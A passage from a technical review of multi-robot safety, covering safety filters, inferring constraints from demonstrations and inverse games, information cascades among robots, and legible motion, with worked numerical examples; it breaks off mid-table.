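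Tuck and colleagues also enlarge obstacles, in their case to stop robots from colliding at corners. They limit the drawbacks by enlarging only part of each obstacle. A demonstrating agent could probably do something similar because it can see its partners. For example, a partner walking behind it does not need an extra metre of clearance from an obstacle in front.

### Where the proof falls short

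The proof assumes that the demonstrating agent is always outside the enlarged radius. But an agent that does not know of an obstacle has no reason to stay outside, and while it is demonstrating, a partner that does know of the obstacle ignores it. The proof therefore requires that more than N time steps have passed in a team of N agents, so that each has demonstrated once and the others could learn what it knows. However, the others learn nothing about an obstacle that was too far away to change the agent's action when it demonstrated.

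The following example shows how this can lead to a collision. Two robots, again 1 m apart with the informed robot at the rear, walk in single file towards an obstacle. They take steps of 0.2 m, and γ is 0.8. The enlarged radius is 1.6 m, and both robots start outside it, at 2.66 m and 1.66 m from the obstacle's centre.

| Step | Demonstrating agent | Informed robot's distance after the step (m) | Uninformed robot's distance after the step (m) |
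|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informed | 2.46 | 1.46 |
| 2 | Uninformed | 2.26 | 1.26 |
| 3 | Informed | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| 4 | Uninformed | 1.86 | 0.86 |
| 5 | Informed | 1.66 | 0.66 |
| 6 | Uninformed | 1.46 | 0.46 |

The informed robot demonstrates three times, but its filter never changes its action, because with γ = 0.8 the filter would only start to do so at about 1.85 m. The robots keep a perfect formation throughout, but at step 6 the informed robot follows public knowledge and keeps walking, and its partner enters the forbidden region.

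One could read the theorem as requiring every demonstrating agent to keep the enlarged distance from every obstacle, including obstacles it does not know about. This reading would exclude the example, but the theorem would then hardly apply to teams that still have something to learn.

A better repair would be to require the informed robot to react early. It must have at least one corrected turn before it reaches the enlarged radius, so its filter must start further from that radius than the team travels in a full round of turns. In the example, the filter starts 0.25 m before the enlarged radius, but the team travels 0.4 m per round. With γ = 0.2, the filter would start 1.23 m before the radius, and the informed robot would have shortened its first step. Nguyen and colleagues say that safety requires a sufficiently large activation distance, but the theorem does not relate this distance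 to the robots' speed or the length of a round.

Another difficulty is that a learning agent that has inferred the obstacle may be inside the enlarged radius when its own turn comes, since the theorem only guarantees that it is outside r. According to *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023), an agent that starts outside its safe set and obeys a barrier condition only approaches the set over time. For example, a robot 0.7 m from the centre with an enlarged radius of 1.6 m and γ = 0.2 would have to move out to 0.95 m in one step. If it can't move that far, its filter has no solution. The team could avoid this by using the enlarged radius only for private obstacles, because all the robots avoid public ones themselves.

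The proof also treats any learning agent outside r as safe once it has inferred the obstacle, which is true only if the agent can stop in time. For robots that control their acceleration, distance alone does not define a safe set in the sense of *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop. If it infers an obstacle when it is 0.1 m from the forbidden region, it will travel 0.15 m into the region. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) build the braking distance into the barrier function, and their robots make an emergency stop if no action satisfies all the constraints.

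Even a robot that can stop in time may face conflicting constraints. The filter checks only the nearest obstacle, so a step away from one obstacle can break the barrier condition for another. Adding every obstacle to the filter would not necessarily help, because there may be no action that satisfies all the conditions at once. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, note that most results on barrier functions cover a single constraint. They prove that several constraints can always be satisfied together when each limits a separate output of the system to a range, but their proof does not account for motor limits. This result does not apply well to the distances to an obstacle and to a partner, since the same movement can change both.

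These gaps mean that the theorem does not guarantee the method's safety, though they do not make it unsafe in practice. In 100 simulated runs, Nguyen and colleagues' teams averaged only 0.1 collisions per run, but the theorem would predict none.

### Moving obstacles and other teams

Nguyen and colleagues extend the method to obstacles that move, including other teams of robots. A team treats the centre of another team as an obstacle whose speed never exceeds v_max. The demonstrating agent does not know where this obstacle will go next, so it prepares for the worst case, in which the obstacle heads straight for the agent's next position at full speed. If c is the vector from the obstacle's current position to the agent's next position, and the obstacle cannot cover this distance in one step, the barrier condition becomes

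(‖c‖ − Δt·v_max)² − r² ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

As a simpler alternative, they suggest keeping the ordinary filter and enlarging the radius to r + Δt·v_max. With steps of 0.1 s and a maximum speed of 1 m/s, this adds 10 cm. They write that this version inherits the safety properties of the worst-case condition, but it covers only one step.

Suppose r is 1 m, γ is 0.2, and an obstacle can move 0.5 m per step, so the enlarged radius is 1.5 m. A robot is meant to stand still, and the obstacle approaches from 1.5 m away. In the first step, the filter lets the robot stay where it is, and the obstacle moves to 1 m away. In the second, the filter makes the robot retreat only 0.12 m while the obstacle advances another 0.5 m, which leaves them 0.62 m apart. Under the worst-case condition, the robot would have retreated 0.41 m in the first step. It would never come closer than 1 m to the obstacle,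 provided it could retreat as fast as the obstacle advanced.

The robot in *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) plans further ahead to protect itself against moving obstacles that its sensors cannot see, such as a car behind a building. The region that a hidden obstacle might occupy expands with time. If the obstacle can move at 1 m/s, the region grows by 2 m in every direction over two seconds. Before acting, the robot checks that a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, would keep it out of this expanding region and end in a state where it could remain safe. A learning agent could use the same precaution near places it cannot see, without waiting for a partner to react.

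Preparing for the worst case can also stop a robot altogether. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a planner in a dense crowd finds no safe way forward. Predicting how others will move allows more efficient routes, but the robot may collide if they behave differently. Robots that treat each other as obstacles may also block each other. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt resolved such deadlocks with a shared rule. A robot that detects a deadlock adds a small sideways push to its movement, always in the same direction, much as drivers keep to one side of the road.

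## What recorded interactions can and cannot reveal

To infer an obstacle from one corrected action, an observer must know which filter produced the correction. An observer with a recording of a whole encounter doesn't need to know γ, or even whether the agents used a filter, but it does need to know what they were trying to achieve. It assumes that the agents chose their paths well and looks for constraints that would make those paths the best available. It can use what it learns only in later encounters.

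### From one demonstrator to several

Researchers first studied this problem with one demonstrator in fixed surroundings. Chou and colleagues start from locally optimal trajectories, meaning ones that no small permitted change would improve. They then search for constraint parameters under which these trajectories satisfy the KKT conditions.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a method for finding the constraints that make recorded behavior most probable. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through either of two equally short corridors and takes the left one on all ten recorded trips. The probability of this is 1 in 1,024 if both corridors are open and the robot is equally likely to choose either, but it is certain if the right one is closed. The method can handle a demonstrator who sometimes chooses badly. But forbidding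 something the demonstrator never did cannot make the recording less probable, so the learner needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints.

In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Malik and colleagues represented the constraint with a neural network, so nobody has to specify its shape in advance. The learner alternates between training a policy that obeys its current guess at the constraint and revising the guess to bring the policy closer to the demonstrator's behavior. While the guess is wrong, the policy may violate the real constraint.

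When two agents avoid each other, each must stay out of a region that moves with the other. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) extends the KKT method to such constraints.

### The conditions at an equilibrium

The method assumes that each recording shows a local Nash equilibrium, which only has to hold against small changes to an agent's own trajectory. Each agent's trajectory then satisfies its own set of KKT conditions, including the stationarity equation

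∇ᵢJᵢ + Σ λᵢ∇ᵢgᵢ(θ) + other terms = 0

Here Jᵢ is agent i's cost, gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 is its unknown constraint at one time step, and the sum runs over all time steps. The symbol ∇ᵢ denotes the gradient with respect to agent i's own trajectory. The other terms come from the dynamics and from constraints that the observer already knows. As before, each multiplier λᵢ cannot be negative and is zero wherever gᵢ(θ) < 0.

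For example, suppose two robots swap places in two steps. Robot 1 goes from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), robot 2 goes the other way, and each minimizes the sum of its squared step lengths. On its own, each would be at (0, 0) after the first step. The recording shows robot 1 at (0, 0.5) and robot 2 at (0, −0.5), so each is 0.5 m from (0, 0), directly away from the other. Minimizing step lengths alone would not produce these positions, so both robots must have an active distance constraint. Since an active constraint holds with equality, each robot's required minimum distance is exactly 1 m.

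If robot 1 had been at (0, 0) and robot 2 at (0, −1), the distance would again have been 1 m, but only robot 2 would have made a detour. The observer could conclude that robot 2 requires 1 m, while robot 1 might require any distance up to 1 m, or none. An observer can therefore use agents' detours to infer whose constraint kept them apart, which is not possible from the distance alone.

This definition of equilibrium treats each agent as if it knew the others' complete paths in advance. It leaves out agents that change their plans in response to each other during the encounter.

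### The search for consistent constraints

Zhang and colleagues turn the conditions into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns can only be 0 or 1. The recorded positions are known, so for circular regions the main unknowns are the radii and the multipliers. The 0–1 variables represent either-or conditions. For example, at each time step, either an agent's multiplier is zero or its distance from the other agent equals its required radius.

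Boxes involve more choices. To be outside a box, an agent has to be beyond at least one of its sides, and the program must work out which. It uses an inequality of this form for each side:

a·p ≥ b − M(1 − z)

where p is the relative position of the two agents, a and b describe the side, M is a very large number and z is 0 or 1. With z = 1, the inequality is the real limit. With z = 0, the right-hand side is so low that the inequality always holds. The program also requires at least one z to be 1.

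If the observer knows the directions of the sides but not how far out they are, the problem is linear except for the 0–1 choices. If it doesn't know the directions either, some unknowns are multiplied together. In that case, Zhang and colleagues solve a looser version, which may accept some parameter values that the exact version would reject.

Real agents rarely follow a perfectly optimal path, so there may be no parameter value that satisfies every equation. In that case, the program minimizes the stationarity error, which is the total amount by which the trajectories violate the stationarity equations, while still requiring the other conditions to hold exactly.

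### Why a single estimate can be unsafe

Several constraints may explain a recording equally well, and a solver that returns one of them does not indicate that the others exist. Zhang and colleagues show the danger with two agents that must each stay out of a box around the other. In the recording, the agents' movements activated the left, right and top sides of the box but not the bottom. The true bottom side was at −4.5, but the solver returned −3, which fitted the recording just as well. A planner that used this estimate sent the agents through the gap between the two values and violated the constraint.

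The safer approach is to keep the set F of all parameter values θ that are consistent with the recordings. According to the paper's first theorem, any trajectory that is safe for every θ in F is also safe under the true constraint. This is because the recorded agents were at equilibrium under the true constraint, so the true parameter satisfies the KKT conditions and belongs to F. By the same argument, a trajectory that violates the constraint for every θ in F is unsafe under the true constraint.

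Many trajectories fall into neither group. In the second version of the example above, the distance robot 1 requires could be anything from 0 to 1 m. A plan that keeps the other robot at a distance of 1 m certainly satisfies robot 1's constraint, while a plan that comes within 0.8 m might or might not. More recordings can only remove values from F, so the set of provably safe plans can grow but never shrink. The looser program for sides of unknown direction keeps the guarantee, because extra values in F only make the planner more cautious.

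The guarantee depends on three assumptions: the true constraint belongs to the family the observer considers, the observer uses the correct costs and dynamics, and the recorded interactions are exact equilibria. If any of these is false, F may not contain the true parameter, and the planner could be wrong about what is safe without any warning.

To plan with the whole set, Zhang and colleagues compute the distance from a candidate trajectory to the nearest trajectory that some θ in F would forbid. Every trajectory closer to the candidate than that is safe, so one calculation verifies many trajectories at once. In the box example, the resulting plan was safe, but it matched the recorded one, so the agents had learned no new way past each other.

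The planner can also test trajectories one at a time. In a simulation with two agents, it went through 70 rounds of 16 random variations, checking whether any consistent constraint would forbid each one. This took the solver 293 seconds, far too long for robots already moving towards each other.

### Constraints that leave no trace

More recordings could have revealed the bottom of the box, because an agent might have come up against it in another encounter. But some constraints would stay hidden no matter how many encounters the observer recorded. Suppose a robot must not exceed 2 m/s but its motors can only reach 1 m/s. The speed limit never affects its movement, so the robot would behave the same way with a limit of 3 m/s or no limit.

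Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that agents who satisfy all their other constraints, including the dynamics, always satisfy one particular constraint with room to spare. That constraint's multiplier is then always zero, so the constraint disappears from the stationarity equation. Changing its parameter to any other value that also leaves room to spare doesn't affect which recordings satisfy the KKT conditions. The two values therefore allow the same set of recordings, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

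In the paper's example, one agent must stay at least 1 m from a second, while the second must stay at least 2 m from the first. They are never closer than 2 m, so the first agent's limit is never active, and the same interactions could occur if it were 1.5 m.

The missing information does no harm while these two agents deal only with each other. But if the first agent later meets a third that requires only 0.5 m, the first agent's 1 m limit starts to matter. An observer that had guessed 0.5 m for the first agent could plan an unsafe encounter. An observer that had kept all the consistent values would allow 2 m, twice as much as necessary. The theorem applies to a fixed group of agents with fixed constraints, so changing the group can make an unlearnable constraint learnable. Designers therefore have a reason to record agents with many different partners.

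### Tests in simulation and on ground robots

In the paper's simulations, the method recovered circular, elliptical and polygonal regions, regions that shift when another agent approaches, and a line-of-sight constraint that requires an agent to keep another within a cone ahead of it. The agents included models of wheeled robots and quadcopters. The time that the solver needed to infer the constraints depended on the number of agents and the shape of the region:

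| Number of agents | Circular regions (s) | Box-shaped regions (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 4 | – | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 5.37 |
| 20 | 0.22 | – |
| 30 | 2.87 | – |
| 100 | 6.24 | – |

A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, so 6.24 seconds is fast. But ten agents with boxes took almost as long, probably because each side of each box adds choices. A tilted four-sided region took 54.86 seconds with only two agents and two recordings.

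Larger groups can also reveal more. When four simulated quadcopters with box-shaped regions crossed paths, the method recovered the whole box. With two quadcopters, some sides were never active, and the method could not recover them.

In another simulation, the observer wrongly assumed that an elliptical region consisted of boxes. Three boxes fit the recording with a stationarity error of zero and roughly matched the ellipse. Such an approximation is useful when the observer doesn't know the true shape, but an error of zero doesn't show that the assumed shape is right. The safety guarantee also doesn't cover any part of the ellipse outside the boxes.

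Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a game model was necessary. They had two robots with required distances of 1 and √2 swap places, then tried to explain the recording as the work of a single planner that minimized the robots' total cost. The best explanation had a stationarity error of 2.5. Such a planner would divide the detour between the robots, whereas at a Nash equilibrium only the robot with the larger required distance has a reason to detour.

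The comparison with a single-agent method is harder to interpret. Three simulated quadcopters had radii of 6, 8 and 9. The single-agent method tried to infer the radius of the second and treated the other two as moving obstacles. It found no radius that fitted and had an error of 1.8. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method could not attribute the gap of 9 between the second and third quadcopters to the third one's constraint. But in their own KKT conditions, each agent also takes the others' paths as given. A radius of 8 should then fit, because a gap of 9 leaves the second quadcopter's constraint inactive.

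In hardware tests, two wheeled ground robots swapped places three times with circular regions and twice with boxes. The method inferred the constraints in 0.03 and 0.23 seconds and used them to plan two new encounters for each shape, all of which were safe. Because the robots did not follow optimal paths exactly, the observer had to minimize the stationarity error, and the theorem does not strictly apply. The paper is also inconsistent about the boxes, reporting reduced accuracy in a figure caption but successful parameter recovery in the appendix.

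These tests show that the method can work despite some imperfection in real movement. They are weaker evidence about agents in general, because the recorded paths came from solving the same kind of game the observer assumed, with costs it already knew. The researchers also chose encounters in which the unknown constraint would be active.

### Telling constraints from costs

An observer could instead assume that agents prefer to keep apart, and infer how strong the preference is. Zhang and colleagues compared their method, which infers a constraint, with one that adds a penalty of −w·log(distance²) to each agent's cost and estimates the weight w. In 100 simulated encounters with different start and goal positions, plans based on the inferred constraint were always safe, while those based on the inferred penalty violated the constraint 36% of the time. The penalty method was faster, averaging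 69 milliseconds against 99.

In the example of the two robots that swap places, a weight of w = 1 reproduces the recorded distance of 1 m exactly. But if the penalty for detours doubles in a new task, robots with the same weight pass each other at 0.71 m, because they trade distance against the detour penalty. Under a constraint, they would still keep 1 m apart.

The comparison favors constraint learning because the agents had a hard limit and the observer knew its form. The logarithmic penalty becomes infinite only when two agents are in the same place, so it cannot represent a limit at a distance of 1 m. A penalty that rose steeply near the true limit might have done better, but the observer would have to know where that limit was.

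*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the constraints and infers the costs. It considers agents with linear dynamics and quadratic costs that share linear constraints. At equilibrium, these agents behave exactly as they would in an unconstrained game with an additional linear term in the costs. An observer that knows neither the costs nor the constraints therefore cannot tell from this behavior whether the costs or the constraints caused it. For example, a car that turns sharply may be following its intended route or avoiding a collision.

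Knowing the constraints helps because a constraint's multiplier must be zero wherever the agent is not at that constraint's limit. Ren and Kamgarpour use this to separate the constraint's effect on behavior from the agent's own aims. Even then, several combinations of costs and multipliers may fit the recorded behavior, and their algorithm selects one of them.

An observer can infer costs and constraints together if it already knows most of both. In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the observer knew the form of the costs and constraints, but not the constraint parameters or one weight in each agent's cost. Their program recovered the constraints in 0.03 seconds.

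### Learning unknown constraints from safe data

Zhang, Chou and Chiu address a different limitation in their later paper about single agents, *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026). They note that KKT methods usually require known dynamics and a known form of constraint. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning requires neither, but it usually has to explore, which takes a lot of data and can be dangerous. Some newer versions learn from a fixed dataset instead, but they still need examples of behavior that may have violated the constraint.

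Their method, counterfactual KKT, learns the constraint only from safe demonstrations. It first trains a neural network to predict how the system moves. For each short stretch of a demonstration, typically 24 steps, it then generates 64 random variations of the demonstrator's actions and uses the network to predict where each would lead. If a variation would have earned more reward than the demonstrator did, including an estimate of later reward, the method treats it as probably forbidden. A second neural network, which represents the constraint, learns to mark such variations as unsafe while accepting the demonstrations and roughly satisfying the KKT conditions.

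The reasoning resembles that of the furniture robot's partner. If a demonstrator walks around an empty patch of floor when crossing it would be quicker, something probably forbids crossing it. Zhang and colleagues prove that any variation on the demonstration that earns more reward must violate the constraint at some point, provided the demonstrator behaves as well as possible and the predictions of movement and later reward are exact. Without these conditions, the method can make false inferences, because the demonstrator may have overlooked a safe shortcut or the network may predict a shortcut that the robot could not take.

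In five simulated locomotion tasks, between 92% and 100% of the selected variations contained a real violation. Looking several steps ahead was important. In a task where a running robot had to stay on one side of a line, none of the selected variations violated the constraint at the first step, but 83% did at the last.

The two sources of information also compensated for each other's weaknesses. In a task that limited the speed of a four-legged robot, the true constraint allowed 77% of the transitions in a test dataset. A network trained only on the KKT conditions allowed 99%, because safe demonstrations contain little information about what is unsafe. A network trained only on the more rewarding variations allowed none. A network trained on both allowed 68%.

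Counterfactual KKT also produced safer behavior than ICSDICE, a method that learns from both expert and possibly unsafe data. Across the five tasks, policies trained with Counterfactual KKT's constraints spent 35% to 97% fewer time steps in violation. With these constraints, the speed-limited robot averaged 2.8 violating steps per 1,000, compared with 87.5 under ICSDICE, but the average in another task was still 74.3. The constraints came from purely safe data, but all the policies in this comparison also learned from a dataset that could contain violations.

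In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The average was 0.71 for counterfactual KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. Every method marked the most suspicious 15% of the maze as forbidden, so the comparison tests how well a method locates forbidden areas more than how well it judges their size. Routes planned with counterfactual KKT still had between 4% and 9% of their time steps in forbidden areas. Such results can help identify where danger may lie, but they can't guarantee that an agent will never violate a constraint.

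When the form of the constraint is known, the researchers instead use the learned dynamics in a mixed-integer program. With one demonstration per task, the program estimated a position limit of −3.0 as −2.98 in one task and −2.05 in another. The estimate was too cautious in the second task, where the demonstration satisfied the KKT conditions less well.

### What each method must know

The methods differ mainly in what the observer has to know beforehand.

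| Method | Dynamics | Agents' aims | Constraint | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse safety filtering | Known | Known nominal action | Known shape, size and γ, unknown position | One corrected action |
| Single-agent KKT methods | Known | Known cost, sometimes with unknown weights | Known form, unknown parameters | A few locally optimal trajectories |
| Inverse games for constraints | Known | Known costs, sometimes with unknown weights | Known form, unknown parameters | A few equilibrium trajectories of all the agents |
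| Inverse games for costs | Known | Inferred | Known | The agents' control policies |
| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | Usually a simulator | Usually a known reward | Often a neural network | Demonstrations and exploration |
| Counterfactual KKT | Learned | Known reward | Neural network, or known form with unknown parameters | Safe demonstrations, about 50,000 steps per locomotion task |

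An observer that knows less about the system generally needs more data and gets weaker guarantees. For two robots of known design, a few recordings and an inverse game can be enough to certify some plans as safe. If nobody can describe the system with equations, a neural network may be the only practical choice, but it doesn't give the observer a set of consistent constraints to check a plan against.

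Counterfactual KKT has so far dealt only with single agents. When several agents interact, one might avoid a variation that looks more rewarding because of how the others would respond, not because a constraint forbids it. Liu and Zhu's *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems* (2022) addresses interacting agents. It divides the demonstrations among several learners, which infer rewards and constraints together. The learners infer the constraints from actions, but they still need to exchange estimates over a network to agree on them.

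## When every agent is both observer and observed

Agents in a working team or on a road watch one another, whereas an observer studying a recorded encounter is not part of it. When one agent avoids a place, it may have detected a danger itself, inferred one from another agent's behavior, or wanted to influence whoever was watching.

### How a group can settle on the wrong action

In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model of people who decide one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. A diner who sees a long queue at one of two restaurants may join it, even though most people in the queue joined only because it was there. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently analysed the same problem in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In an information cascade, an agent's best action no longer depends on its private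 information.

Suppose robots arrive one at a time at a corridor that is equally likely to be open or blocked. Each has a sensor that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each robot sees whether earlier robots entered the corridor or avoided it, but not their sensor readings. It chooses the action that is more likely to be right, and follows its own reading if the evidence is tied.

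The first robot follows its own reading. The second does too, because a reading that contradicts the first robot's action only produces a tie. The third robot can therefore infer both readings from the two actions. If both robots avoided the corridor, the third avoids it too, whatever its sensor shows, because its own reading can cancel only one of theirs. Its action then reveals nothing about its reading, so the fourth robot and every robot after it are in the same position.

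If the first two robots act differently, their readings cancel and the third robot starts afresh. Each new pair is right together with probability 0.7² = 0.49, wrong together with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. Since a split only postpones the outcome, the probability that the group settles on the wrong action is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%

Adding more robots does not reduce this figure, because on average only about 3.4 of them act on their own readings before a cascade starts. If 25 robots pooled their readings and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Five robots doing the same would be wrong about 16% of the time, which is roughly the error rate of a cascade of any length.

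The group's error rate depends on how agents break ties. The 15.5% figure follows from the rule in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 review of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues. In the 1992 paper, an agent with tied evidence tosses a coin, and the group is then wrong about 24.7% of the time, because the second robot sometimes copies the first against its own reading and the third cannot tell when this has happened.

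An observer who forgets that robots copy each other will be far too confident. If ten robots in a row avoid the corridor and the observer treats their actions as independent evidence, it will put the odds of a blockage at about 4,800 to 1. The correct odds are 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%, because only the first two actions carried information.

For the same reason, cascades are fragile. If every robot can see one contrary reading of the same quality, it offsets one of the two that started the cascade. The next robot's own reading then matters again, even if a thousand robots have already followed the first two.

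Giving the first robot a slightly better sensor can make the group wrong more often. Suppose its sensor is right 71% of the time and the other robots know this. Every later robot then trusts the first robot's reading over its own, so the group is wrong 29% of the time, almost twice as often as when all the sensors were equally accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that some courts avoid this problem by having their most junior judges vote first.

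### Robots that avoid a place because others do

If a group of robots wrongly decides that the corridor is open, the next robot gets stuck in it, and the others can see that. But nothing happens that could correct the mistake if the group wrongly decides that the corridor is blocked, because no robot goes in. The basic model leaves out this difference, since it treats both mistakes alike and assumes that nobody sees how earlier choices turned out.

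Caution makes this second mistake more likely. Suppose that entering a blocked corridor is nine times as bad as avoiding an open one, so that a robot should enter only if the probability of a blockage is below 10%. A single clear reading reduces the probability only from 50% to 30%, so the first robot avoids the corridor whatever its sensor shows. The second robot therefore learns nothing from that choice and avoids the corridor regardless of its own reading, as does the rest of the team.

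Finer actions can help, because a robot that adjusts its speed slightly in response to its reading reveals something about it. But in an earlier version of the 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that adding one intermediate option can backfire. Suppose the options are 0 (avoid), ½ (enter slowly) and 1 (enter at full speed), the right choice is 0 or 1, and the loss is the squared error. An agent that follows a 70% reading to one of the extremes has an expected loss of 0.3, while the middle option guarantees a loss of 0.25. Every agent therefore takes the middle option, and nobody learns anything. With five evenly spaced options, the group's typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

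A safety filter can vary its correction continuously, which should make copying easier to detect. But it makes no correction while the constraint is inactive, and some choices, such as which corridor to take, are discrete.

The round-robin algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues keeps private and public knowledge separate so that robots do not mistake copied behavior for new evidence. When a robot swerves around an obstacle it learned about from a partner, that obstacle is already public. The other robots check each obstacle they infer against those they know, so they do not count the swerve as a second sighting. They learn something new only from a correction that public knowledge does not explain.

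This prevents copied avoidance from being mistaken for confirmation, but it does not stop the original error. Each robot keeps a list of obstacles without probabilities, and the algorithm only adds to the list. If one robot's sensor detects an obstacle that is not there, a single demonstration can put it on every robot's list, and a robot whose sensor shows clear floor has no way to remove it.

A team with unreliable sensors could instead record how many robots had detected each obstacle independently. This would work only if each robot acted on its own reading alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly argued in 1992 that a group might do better if nobody could see the first few agents' actions until those agents had all acted. The early agents would be worse off. In the corridor example, each would be wrong 30% of the time, and a robot that ignored its partners' knowledge might drive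 into an obstacle they had already found.

### What one agent believes about another

In a cascade, the agents are uncertain about the world. They can also be wrong about each other. Suppose that two robots stand 6 m apart and want to meet. Each minimizes

q · (remaining gap)² + (distance it moves)²

where the weight q measures how much it cares about meeting. Both have q = 1. If they know this, each moves 2 m at the Nash equilibrium. But if each believes that the other has q = 4, it expects the other to come 4 m and moves only 1 m itself. The robots end up 4 m apart.

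Most inverse-game methods assume that the agents know each other's objectives and only the observer does not. An observer who assumed this would conclude that both robots have q = ¼. That value reproduces their moves exactly, so the observer could not detect the mistake from those moves. Once the robots had corrected their beliefs, the observer would predict their next meeting badly.

*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) calls this standard approach level-1 inference. In the paper's level-2 version, the observer also infers what each agent believes about the others. For each agent, the method solves a separate hypothetical game using that agent's estimated aims and beliefs, and keeps only that agent's part of the solution. It then combines these parts and adjusts the estimates to bring the result closer to the observed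 movements.

They tested it on two simulated cars that both wanted the same lane of a two-lane road. In 64 simulations, they varied where each car believed the other was heading. Cars with correct beliefs changed lanes successfully. Moderate errors sometimes led to aggressive manoeuvres, and large errors often led to deadlock, in which each car waited for a move the other never intended to make. A level-1 observer of the deadlock might conclude that both cars wanted to stay where they were.

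In one case that began with a deadlock, the observer measured the cars' positions with errors of about 10 cm and used the latest 1.5 seconds of data. At first, both methods wrongly estimated that the cars were aiming for the middle of the road. When the second car began to change lanes, the level-2 method quickly recovered what that car had believed about the first. It never fully recovered what the first car believed about the second. Like an inactive constraint, that belief was hard to observe because it no longer affected how the first car drove once the cars had separated.

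The additional unknowns also make the answer less certain. In the meeting example, any combination in which the believed weight is 5q − 1 explains a robot's 1 m move. Khan and colleagues prove that the level-2 problem is not convex even for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In their counterexample, two sets of parameters have losses of 0.061 and 0.603, but the loss halfway between them is 0.404, above their average of 0.332. A method that lowers the loss step by step may therefore stop at an explanation that is only locally best.

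The unknowns in these experiments are the cars' target lanes, which are part of their cost functions. The cars must also stay at least 2 m apart, but the observer knows this constraint from the start.

### Learning from an agent that is still learning

In the meeting example, a robot can make the same mistake about its partner that an outside observer can. Robot 1 sees robot 2 move 1 m. If robot 1 assumes that robot 2 knows robot 1's weight, it infers that robot 2 has q = 0.4. If robot 1 realizes that robot 2 believes this weight is 4, it correctly infers that robot 2 has q = 1.

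Soltanian and Zhang (2026), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, turn this idea into an algorithm called N-PACE. At each time step, an agent predicts its partner's action, compares the prediction with what the partner did, and updates its estimate of the partner's cost:

new estimate = old estimate − α · (predicted action − observed action) · (slope of the prediction)

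The learning rate α sets the size of the update, and the slope is how much the prediction changes with the estimate. Earlier methods make the prediction as if the partner were an expert who already knew the agent's cost. N-PACE uses the partner's current estimate of that cost, which the agent calculates by running the partner's learning rule on its own past actions. If both agents know each other's starting estimates, they compute the same pair of estimates at every step without exchanging messages.

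Soltanian and Zhang prove that N-PACE converges for a class of problems in which an agent's action depends linearly on its own unknown parameter, such as a goal position. Convergence requires a small enough learning rate and varied enough behavior from the agents, and noisy measurements leave some error in the estimates. Treating the partner as an expert adds a term that links the two agents' errors, and the estimates may then fail to converge whatever the learning rate.

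The assumption that an agent knows how its partner learns is realistic for machines of the same design, but less so for people. The researchers tested part of it with two simulated cars merging into one lane. Each car's guess about the other's starting estimate was off by up to 70%. N-PACE converged in all 50 runs, but the estimates began to diverge when the errors were larger.

The largest test had two cars cross an intersection 300 times, each car with a random level of aggressiveness unknown to the other. The cars collided in 13 runs when each treated the other as an expert, and in four runs with N-PACE.

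The cars in this test trade off distance from each other against speed and effort. Neither N-PACE nor the level-2 method infers a constraint, so their results are only indirect evidence about safety limits. The problem these methods address still arises with constraints. If a robot assumes that its partner already knows about an obstacle, it may leave too little room for the partner's mistakes, and the partner may take the robot's behavior as evidence that there is nothing to avoid.

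### Acting in order to inform

An agent that knows others are learning from it can choose actions that are easier to interpret. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

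Suppose that a robot starts at (0, 0) and its goal is at (1, 4), with another possible goal at (−1, 4), all in metres. Suppose also that an observer considers a path about 150 times less likely for each extra metre of detour. The most predictable path is a straight line. When the robot reaches (0.25, 1) on this line, the observer gives the correct goal a probability of about 69%. If the robot instead veers right to (0.75, 1) before heading for the goal, that probability is about 91% when it reaches (0.75, 1). This detour makes the whole path 14 cm, or about 3%, longer.

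Exaggeration can mislead an observer who doesn't expect it. In the earlier worked example, an obstacle centred 3 m away made the filter shorten a robot's step from 0.5 m to 0.28 m. If the robot moves only 0.20 m to make its reaction more obvious, a partner that inverts the filter will place the obstacle about 2.34 m away. To avoid this error, the partner would need to know how much the robot was exaggerating.

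Soltanian and Zhang add deliberate signalling to N-PACE. Each car minimizes its usual cost plus η times the squared error its partner will have after the next update. The table shows the results for the same 300 intersection crossings.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Average control effort (m/s²) | Average crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars know each other's costs | 0 | 5.00 | 1.497 |
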